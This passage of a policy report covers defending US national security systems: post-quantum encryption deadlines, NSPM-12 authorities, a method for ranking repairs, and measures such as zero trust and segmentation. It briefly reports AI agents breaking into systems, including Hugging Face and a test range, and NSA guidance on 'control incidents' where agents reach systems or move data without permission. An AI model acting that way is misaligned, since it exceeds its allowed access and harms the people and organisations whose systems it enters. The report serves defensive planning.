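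Martin reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". This should reassure bank customers but not the owners of classified networks, who worry most about attacks by foreign intelligence services.

The rules on approved encryption may also give owners of national security systems better protection. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, none of which was approved for national security systems. If those are the weak methods, a system that follows the rules should not depend on them. The danger would then be mostly in noncompliant equipment and ordinary contractor networks, and nobody has published a count of either.

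The NSA also wants more control over this kind of research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial users can do with AI models. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency has already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and wants a "first look" at any future findings. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument because a foreign laboratory with a similar model might well do the same. However, withholding the methods probably still gives defenders some time.

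### The algorithms national security systems must adopt

CNSS Policy 15 sets out which public algorithms national security systems may use. It requires a set that the NSA calls the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. The main changes are:

| Purpose | Previously approved | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | RSA-3072 or larger, or P-384 | ML-KEM-1024 |
| General signatures | RSA-3072 or larger, or P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
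| Signing software and firmware | RSA-3072 or larger, or P-384 | LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87 |
| Encrypting the data itself | AES-256 | AES-256 |

LMS and XMSS do not use lattices, so they give firmware some protection if lattice methods fail. AES-256 stays in use because quantum computers threaten it much less than the algorithms being replaced. The NSA also supplies secret algorithms for some military equipment, and outsiders can't judge whether those need replacing too.

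### Deadlines before and after the warning

Under Policy 15's existing schedule, newly acquired equipment must support CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027. By the end of 2030, owners must phase out equipment that can't support it, and use of the new algorithms becomes mandatory at the end of 2031. The policy allows exceptions to all three dates.

In June, Executive Order 14412 set deadlines for the wider government. Matishak and Martin report that the most important systems must replace their key agreement methods by 2030 and their signature methods by 2031, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish the transition. But Otto reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. The two accounts would be compatible if the 2030 deadline applied only to the most important systems.

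The December warning added urgency but set no new public date for national security systems. As National Manager, the NSA's director can issue binding directives for these systems, but the warning was only advice. Other timetables may change sooner. NIST had published its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only in October. By 3 December, according to Soghoian, it was preparing a faster schedule for retiring the old methods. Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

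Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. An AI company runs mostly modern software in data centres, so its timetable is a poor guide to how quickly a navy could replace its encryption.

### Inventory, keys and hardware

Replacing encryption starts with an inventory. Encryption is often built into products, so an operator may not know which algorithm a radio or a database connection uses. NSA asked system owners to list their public-key algorithms, their digital signatures and the methods their devices use to check firmware. AI could probably help search source code for old algorithms, but it can't identify the algorithms in a sealed chip without documentation.

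Key management takes longer because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If one ally or ship isn't ready, everyone who communicates with it must keep the old method available, and an attacker may be able to make other devices use the old method too. Organisations also have to replace the certificates that confirm which key belongs to each device, starting with those of the authorities that issue them.

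The new signatures are much larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for one using P-384. A slow military radio that carries 2,400 bits a second would need about 15 seconds to send the new signature and a third of a second to send the old one. Engineers may have to redesign how such a radio proves its identity, rather than just install new software.

Some equipment can't switch to new cryptography. Many devices contain a chip that checks the signature on each firmware update, and the checking method may be built permanently into the hardware. Anyone who could forge that signature could make a malicious update pass this check, although monitoring might catch it later. This is particularly dangerous on an isolated network, because staff would carry the update across the air gap themselves.

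Hurst notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment for decades. A radio bought in December 2026 with fixed, older cryptography and a 25-year life would still be in service 20 years after the 2031 deadline. Requiring the new algorithms when buying the radio is much cheaper than replacing it early. NSA also wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power so that owners can change algorithms again. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) justifies this kind of flexibility on the grounds that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

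Soghoian warns that replacing encryption in a hurry could take down important systems. He fears an upgrade as large as the one for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He also reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, considers the replacement a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. That seems right for most equipment, but less clearly so for links that carry information that must stay secret for a very long time.

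### How long must the secret last?

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether a switch to new encryption will finish in time. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the adversary will be able to read some traffic while it must still be secret.

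Suppose the names of intelligence sources must stay secret for 25 years, an adversary will be able to break the current encryption 10 years from now, and replacing that encryption will take 5 years. Messages sent in the 15 years before today will still be sensitive when the encryption is broken, as will those sent during the replacement. If the same algorithm protected all these messages and the adversary recorded them, 20 years of traffic will be exposed. Finishing the replacement in 2 years would reduce the total to 17 years, but it would not protect the 15 years of messages already sent.

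The table compares this with three other cases, and with a break in only 3 years. All the figures are illustrative.

| What needs protecting | Must last (x) | Switch takes (y) | Exposed if break comes in 10 years | Exposed if break comes in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of sources | 25 years | 5 years | 20 years of traffic | 27 years of traffic |
| A weapon's design | 15 years | 5 years | 10 years of traffic | 17 years of traffic |
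| A submarine's patrol route | 3 months | 5 years | None | About 2 years of traffic |
| Firmware signatures on a weapon | Not applicable | 12 years | 2 years of possible forgery | 9 years of possible forgery |

Unlike encrypted data, a recorded digital signature gives an attacker nothing to decrypt later, so the danger starts only when someone breaks the signature scheme. It lasts until the owner replaces the equipment that relies on the scheme. Replacing hardware can therefore be urgent if it takes 12 years, even if the hardware carries no lasting secrets.

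AI makes z much harder to estimate. Outsiders can follow progress in quantum computers to some extent, because somebody has to build the machines. A mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers could arrive without warning, and the first people to find it may keep it secret. The owner of the submarine link could reasonably have waited when a break seemed ten years away, but can't safely wait if it might come in three.

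Owners who can't replace a link soon can still protect it. A courier can deliver a secret key to both ends, and the devices can combine it with the key they agree on by the older public-key method. An attacker who breaks the public-key method would still need the delivered key. This is practical for a few important links but hard for thousands of devices.

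## Who can order repairs and what should come first

The NSA could probably have made its December advice on encryption an order. Two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026 set out who can order repairs to national security systems. Neither ranks the systems, so officials still have to decide which repairs come first.

### Section 2 of the executive order

Section 2 of the 2 June executive order gave the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) 30 days, until 2 July, to "prioritize the cyber defense" of national security systems through "appropriate and expeditious action". The section specifies no measures for these systems and no standard for judging whether the committee has done enough.

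The head of the Pentagon got the same instruction and deadline for all the department's information systems. The instructions for civilian systems are much more specific. CISA had to release binding directives, which it did with Directive 26-04. It also had to expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

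A civilian department's classified network falls under the vague instruction, because CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems. The order also uses "prioritize" for all three groups of systems, so it gives little support for repairing classified systems first.

There may be good reasons for the vagueness. A public list of measures could show attackers where classified networks are weak, and the White House was about to rebuild the committee it had just instructed. The section's silence on defence contractors is harder to explain. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of expert reactions by Rosen and O'Brien, the researcher Jam Kraprayoon notes that small contractors make up roughly 80% of the defence industrial base. Many hold sensitive military data but can't afford to defend themselves against a state, and Chinese groups have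 used them as a way in.

### The powers in NSPM-12

On 12 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), which is specifically about national security systems. It cancelled National Security Directive 42, which had governed these systems since 1990, and Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 of 2022.

The White House re-established CNSS with four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the NSA's deputy national manager. A National Security Council official chairs it. The old committee had about 20 voting departments and agencies, so the new one can probably decide faster. But the State Department, which runs ClassNet, has no seat and is not listed among those who can recommend advisers.

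CNSS can set standing rules for every national security system. It can also direct a single agency to take "any lawful action" on a system to deal with a known or reasonably suspected threat, which could presumably include disconnecting the system. Agencies must comply. The systems must also meet or exceed NIST's security standards unless CNSS decides otherwise.

The NSA's director, as National Manager, can issue emergency directives without waiting for the committee, but only if there is a substantial threat to these systems or intelligence that an adversary is able to target them and intends to. The directives also cover systems that contractors run for agencies. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) warns contractors that they could have to make changes at short notice and without their consent.

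The director lost power in one respect. Under the Biden memorandum, the director, as National Manager, could also issue standing orders called binding operational directives. NSPM-12 told CNSS to decide which of these to adopt as its own, and the director must then withdraw the originals.

The administration wants civilian departments' systems to have defences "commensurate" with those of military and intelligence systems, according to the White House fact sheet. The White House budget office checks whether the departments comply, and the NSA can lend it staff. The NSA can also examine a department's system for weaknesses, but it must first tell that department's chief information officer.

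These powers have limits. NSPM-12 provides no money, so an agency could receive an order to replace equipment it can't afford to replace. The memorandum also rules out any measure that would impede military or intelligence activities. A commander who did not want to take a system offline for repairs could cite that clause.

### Definitions, inventories and incident reports

The executive order defines national security systems by citing 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6)(A), which contains the five functions and the test for classified information. The exception for routine business systems is in subparagraph (B). The order does not cite (B), but (A) refers to it, so the exception probably still applies.

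NSPM-12 cites all of 3552(b)(6) and adds the Pentagon and intelligence systems in sections 3553(e)(2) and (e)(3). The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security Department of Defense* (2022) had already used this wider definition. It described the same sections as covering "all other" Pentagon and intelligence systems, which is broader than the statute's test of a debilitating impact.

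The difference between the two definitions matters most for the Pentagon. The order left an unclassified supply system to the head of the Pentagon, while under NSPM-12 the same system may also be subject to CNSS directives. For a civilian department with no intelligence role, the two definitions cover the same systems, and neither definition covers a water company's systems.

Each agency must also keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the NSA. The inventory need only include the total number of information systems the agency has, how many are national security systems and how many are not. An agency could meet that minimum without recording which of its networks run a product with a newly discovered flaw.

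The NSA's director recommends standards for reporting incidents, including how serious an incident must be before an agency has to report it. Under the memorandum's wording, these recommendations were due by 11 August. CNSS then has 60 days to put them into its policies. Agencies have 60 days from the release of the standards to update their own policies, so their deadline could be as late as 9 December. National Law Review instead gives 11 August as the agencies' deadline.

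### Deadlines and public results

The table lists the deadlines in both documents for national security systems. The last two rows assume that CNSS and the NSA used all the time allowed for earlier steps.

| Deadline | Task | Public result by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | CNSS and the Pentagon prioritise the defence of their systems | No CNSS action; some NSA guidance |
| 12 July | CNSS revises its operating procedures | None |
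| 11 August | CNSS issues a roadmap for 2027 and forms a group to settle which civilian systems are national security systems | None |
| 11 August | NSA's director recommends incident reporting standards and agrees with the budget office on lending staff | None |
| 10 September | CNSS decides which NSA directives to keep, reviews its own policies and cloud rules, and reports on classified cloud services for civilian agencies | None |
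| 10 September | NSA's director recommends a policy on secure unclassified calls between agencies | None |
| 10 October | CNSS asks cloud providers for secure settings and adopts the incident standards | None |
| 9 December | CNSS finishes cancelling or revising old policies, and agencies adopt the incident standards | Not yet due |

"None" means that no result appears to be public, though the work may still have been done. NSA's public list of advisories includes no CNSS roadmap or emergency directive between late July and late November, but some NSA documents are open only to holders of a Pentagon access card. NSPM-12 also requires a portal for CNSS guidance on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, where system owners could read a directive that outsiders never see. Publishing the details might help attackers, but confirming that CNSS had met a deadline probably would not.

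The Nextgov commentary *NSPM-12* (2026) praised the memorandum for its named officials and "hard deadlines", and said it left agencies less room for delay than most such documents. That is fair, but every deadline is for a policy, report, request or agreement rather than a repair, so CNSS could meet them all even if no one fixed any of the flaws on classified networks.

The clearest public guidance on repairs is the NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026), published in September for the Pentagon, its contractors and national security systems. It sorts defensive measures into four tiers by how soon to start them. In *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, Bernstein (2026) reported on 3 December that Pentagon leaders were also putting more effort into securing old hardware. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical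 machinery, such as pumps and generators.

### A way to rank repairs

Officials with limited staff could rank repairs by how much harm each month of work would prevent. For each repair, they would need to estimate the chance that an attacker compromises the system in a year, the harm if that happens, the share of the risk that the repair would remove, and how many months of work it would take.

Score = chance of compromise × harm × share of risk removed ÷ labour

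To put different harms on one scale, let one point equal the harm of a medium-sized region going a day without safe water. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| System | Chance of compromise in a year | Harm | Share of risk removed | Labour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency's classified system | 6% | 200 points | 50% | 20 staff-months | 0.30 |
| Regional water utility | 20% | 5 points | 80% | 4 staff-months | 0.20 |
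| Classified logistics network | 4% | 300 points | 50% | 40 staff-months | 0.15 |
| Weapons system | 1% | 1,000 points | 40% | 200 staff-months | 0.02 |

The utility is easy to break into and cheap to repair. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that recent attacks hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from other parts of the network. Attackers can rarely reach the weapon, but repairing it is expensive because it means replacing and retesting electronics.

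Without repairs, the expected harm is 12 points a year for each of the two classified networks, 10 for the weapon and 1 for the utility. Taking the cost of repairs into account moves the utility from last priority to second and puts the weapon last.

The harm scores involve a value judgement. At 300 points, a break-in to the logistics network counts as much as 60 five-day water outages. Someone who scored the break-in above 600 points would repair the logistics network first, while someone who scored the harm from the civilian agency's system below about 133 points, instead of 200, would start with the utility.

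### Assumptions that change the order

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | New scores | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI triples the chance of compromise for all four systems | Civilian agency 0.90, utility 0.60, logistics 0.45, weapon 0.06 | None, since the order is the same |
| AI triples it only for the three government systems | Civilian agency 0.90, logistics 0.45, utility 0.20, weapon 0.06 | Sensitive systems first |
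| The utility also supplies a military base, which triples the harm | Utility 0.60, civilian agency 0.30, logistics 0.15, weapon 0.02 | Weaker networks first |
| The logistics network restricts removable drives instead of patching, which removes 30% of the risk in 4 staff-months | Logistics 0.90, civilian agency 0.30, utility 0.20, weapon 0.02 | Hardened networks |
| AI models halve the utility's labour | Utility 0.40, civilian agency 0.30, logistics 0.15, weapon 0.02 | Wide access |

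More capable AI justifies repairing classified systems first only if it raises their risk by a larger proportion than it raises other systems' risk. That is plausible for attackers who are already inside a classified system, because AI adds little to an attack on a utility with default passwords, which was already easy to break into. But AI also lets attackers try many more utilities, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

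The military base example is realistic. According to Lawfare, bases in the United States depend on private companies, cities and rural cooperatives for nearly all their electricity, water, fuel and telecommunications. An interruption to any of these could delay a deployment, so a planner who wanted only to protect military operations might repair some utilities before some classified networks.

The row on removable drives shows why it is better to rank repairs than systems. The logistics network's risk is the same, but it moves from third to first because its operators chose a measure that takes less staff time. The weapon can move up in the same way. If unplugging a little-used maintenance connection removed 20% of the weapon's risk and took 5 staff-months, that measure would score 0.40, 20 times the score for replacing the electronics.

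Wide access would change the order only if models cut the utility's labour by more than a third. If finding flaws took a quarter of the work and models eliminated only that part, the utility's score would rise to 0.27 and it would stay second. Kraprayoon makes a similar point about hospitals, where small security teams would struggle to use a powerful model without tools that fit their work and people to help install them.

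Repairs to shared software can score higher than any of these. Suppose a supplier spends 10 staff-months fixing a product that runs on 100 networks like the logistics network, and the fix removes only 1% of the risk on each. The fix would prevent 12 points of harm a year, for a score of 1.2. If installing it took another 10 staff-months across the 100 networks, the score would still be 0.6. This supports starting with shared software, provided the classified networks install the fix.

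The method has serious gaps. A repair that takes six years may need to start now, even if its score is low. Staff can't always move from one repair to another, since an engineer with a security clearance who knows a missile's electronics may not be able to help at a waterworks. CNSS also has no authority over water companies. Comparing repairs to national security systems with repairs to utilities is therefore mainly a job for Congress and the White House, which divide the money. CNSS and the NSA need to compare repairs within the systems they can direct.

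### Quicker measures

Most of the cheaper measures are part of zero trust, the practice of checking every request, even those from inside the network. The Pentagon plans to adopt it by the end of fiscal year 2027, according to Breaking Defense. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the work into 152 activities in five phases. By late May, NSA (2026) had published guidance for the first three phases.

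The first phase, Discovery, is largely an inventory, and so is the first step in the hygiene guide. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that an inventory is also the first of six steps in the NSA's December advice on encryption. Staff can't patch or disconnect a machine they don't know about, though an inventory alone doesn't stop attacks. A useful inventory has to cover much more than the three numbers in NSPM-12. The NSA wants it to include hardware, software, user accounts and data flows. Automated tools can collect most of this on an office network, but scanning can crash old control equipment, so somebody may have to inspect a weapon or a pumping station by hand.

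Removing exposed services is usually the easiest way to stop remote attackers. Closing an unused connection can take minutes, though checking that nobody needs it may take days. On an isolated network, the same work means removing links between internal machines, so an intruder can reach fewer of them. Removing connections also makes some jobs less convenient, since an engineer who used to repair a pump from home has to drive to it.

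Identity controls make a stolen password less useful. The NSA wants logins that resist phishing, such as those that use a physical card or key, and administrator rights that expire after a set time. These controls would have hindered many of the intrusions by AI agents in 2026, which often relied on reused login details. They do less against a disloyal employee with valid access or an exploit that bypasses the login. Old software may not support them, and in a crisis an expired permission could lock out the person who has to fix the system.

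Segmentation limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine. If an attacker must cross two guarded passages and has a 30% chance of getting through each, the attacker reaches the target 9% of the time. If a better AI model raises each chance to 70%, the figure rises to 49%, so segmentation stops 51% of attacks instead of 91%. Segmentation also takes a lot of work, because engineers must learn which machines need to communicate before they block all other connections. On a classified system, the redesign may need a new authorisation.

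Monitoring limits how long an intruder can work unnoticed. Its main expense is staff, since keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people. The hygiene guide's later tiers therefore automate some responses, such as quarantining a machine that behaves strangely. Automation is the only realistic way to respond within seconds, but an intruder who can make a command system look infected may cause the defenders' own software to disconnect it. The guide recommends testing automated responses in controlled settings and keeping people involved where appropriate.

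Recovery plans reduce the harm from a successful attack. Tested backups, spare equipment and practice at working without the network can cut an outage from a week to a day, which is very valuable for a utility or a logistics network. These measures are nearly useless once a spy has copied a list of intelligence sources. Practice also takes time from the people who run the system.

An agency that runs AI agents needs a plan for incidents those agents cause, in addition to its plan for ordinary intrusions. In October the NSA and other agencies published ten practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as reaching systems without permission, moving sensitive data or exploiting vulnerabilities. The guidance mainly concerns incidents during testing and uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. It applies to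 the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face, and the agencies consider it particularly important for people who protect national security systems.

### Replacing and rebuilding software

Replacing legacy software removes flaws that no supplier will patch. It is often the most expensive measure, because the new system has to work with everything connected to the old one and operators need training. It also introduces new flaws. Where replacement will take years, operators can put newer equipment in front of the old system to check who connects to it. On 8 October NSA released guidance on applying zero trust to operational technology despite the technology's limitations. The guidance includes a manageable starting point for owners who now rely on perimeter defences.

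Programmers can prevent some kinds of flaw when they write the code. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of the computer's memory, and an attacker can often use this to take control of the machine. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their main products to such errors. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of them automatically.

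Owners can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all their old code. Google wrote much of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This approach would help much less with a weapon whose software rarely changes. Memory-safe languages also don't fix weak passwords or programs that correctly follow a bad rule.

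Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In a Pentagon research programme in the 2010s, engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around a verified operating-system core called seL4. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls.

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years. AI is probably reducing this work, since models have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. But people still have to specify what the program should do, and a proof can't protect against a threat they left out. For now, verification makes most sense for small programs that protect a lot, such as the software that reads files at a cross-domain gateway.

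### The objection that this is old advice

Security specialists have recommended inventories, better logins and network segmentation for decades. Critics can fairly ask why agencies should expect the same measures to work against a new kind of attacker.

The NSA writes that its own testers and investigators keep finding default settings, too little segmentation and inadequate monitoring. It also says it has validated the measures in its hygiene guide against "AI-generated exploitation plans" and vulnerabilities that AI identified. This is relevant evidence, but the guide gives no success rates and does not describe the tests. A plan written by a model is also easier to defend against than an agent that adapts when a step fails.

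AI can also make established measures, such as faster patching, more valuable. Suppose an unpatched flaw has a 0.1% chance of being exploited each day. Cutting the time to install a patch from 90 days to 14 lowers the chance of exploitation before the patch is installed from about 9% to 1%. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5%, the same cut lowers it from 36% to 7%, so the same work prevents about four times as many break-ins.

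The objection is stronger when the attacker is one of the most capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy despite the range's separate domains and automated protection. Even allowing for the router mistake and the lack of a security team, the result suggests that basic measures will not reliably stop the best models. These measures will still stop many weaker attackers and give defenders more time to notice the others.

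A bigger problem is that agencies don't finish the work. In November, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed federal guidance in their zero trust plans. Agencies blamed limited staff and money, among other things. GAO was reviewing plans, so even the other five agencies may not have put all of the guidance into practice.

Binding orders could help with measures that agencies neglect but can afford. Greig reports that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wants CISA to issue one for the control equipment in the more than 8,000 buildings of civilian agencies. CNSS can already issue such orders for national security systems. It could, for example, give every owner 60 days to list the machines on each network, close unused connections and remove default passwords. An order to replace old weapon electronics would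 achieve much less unless Congress also paid for the work.
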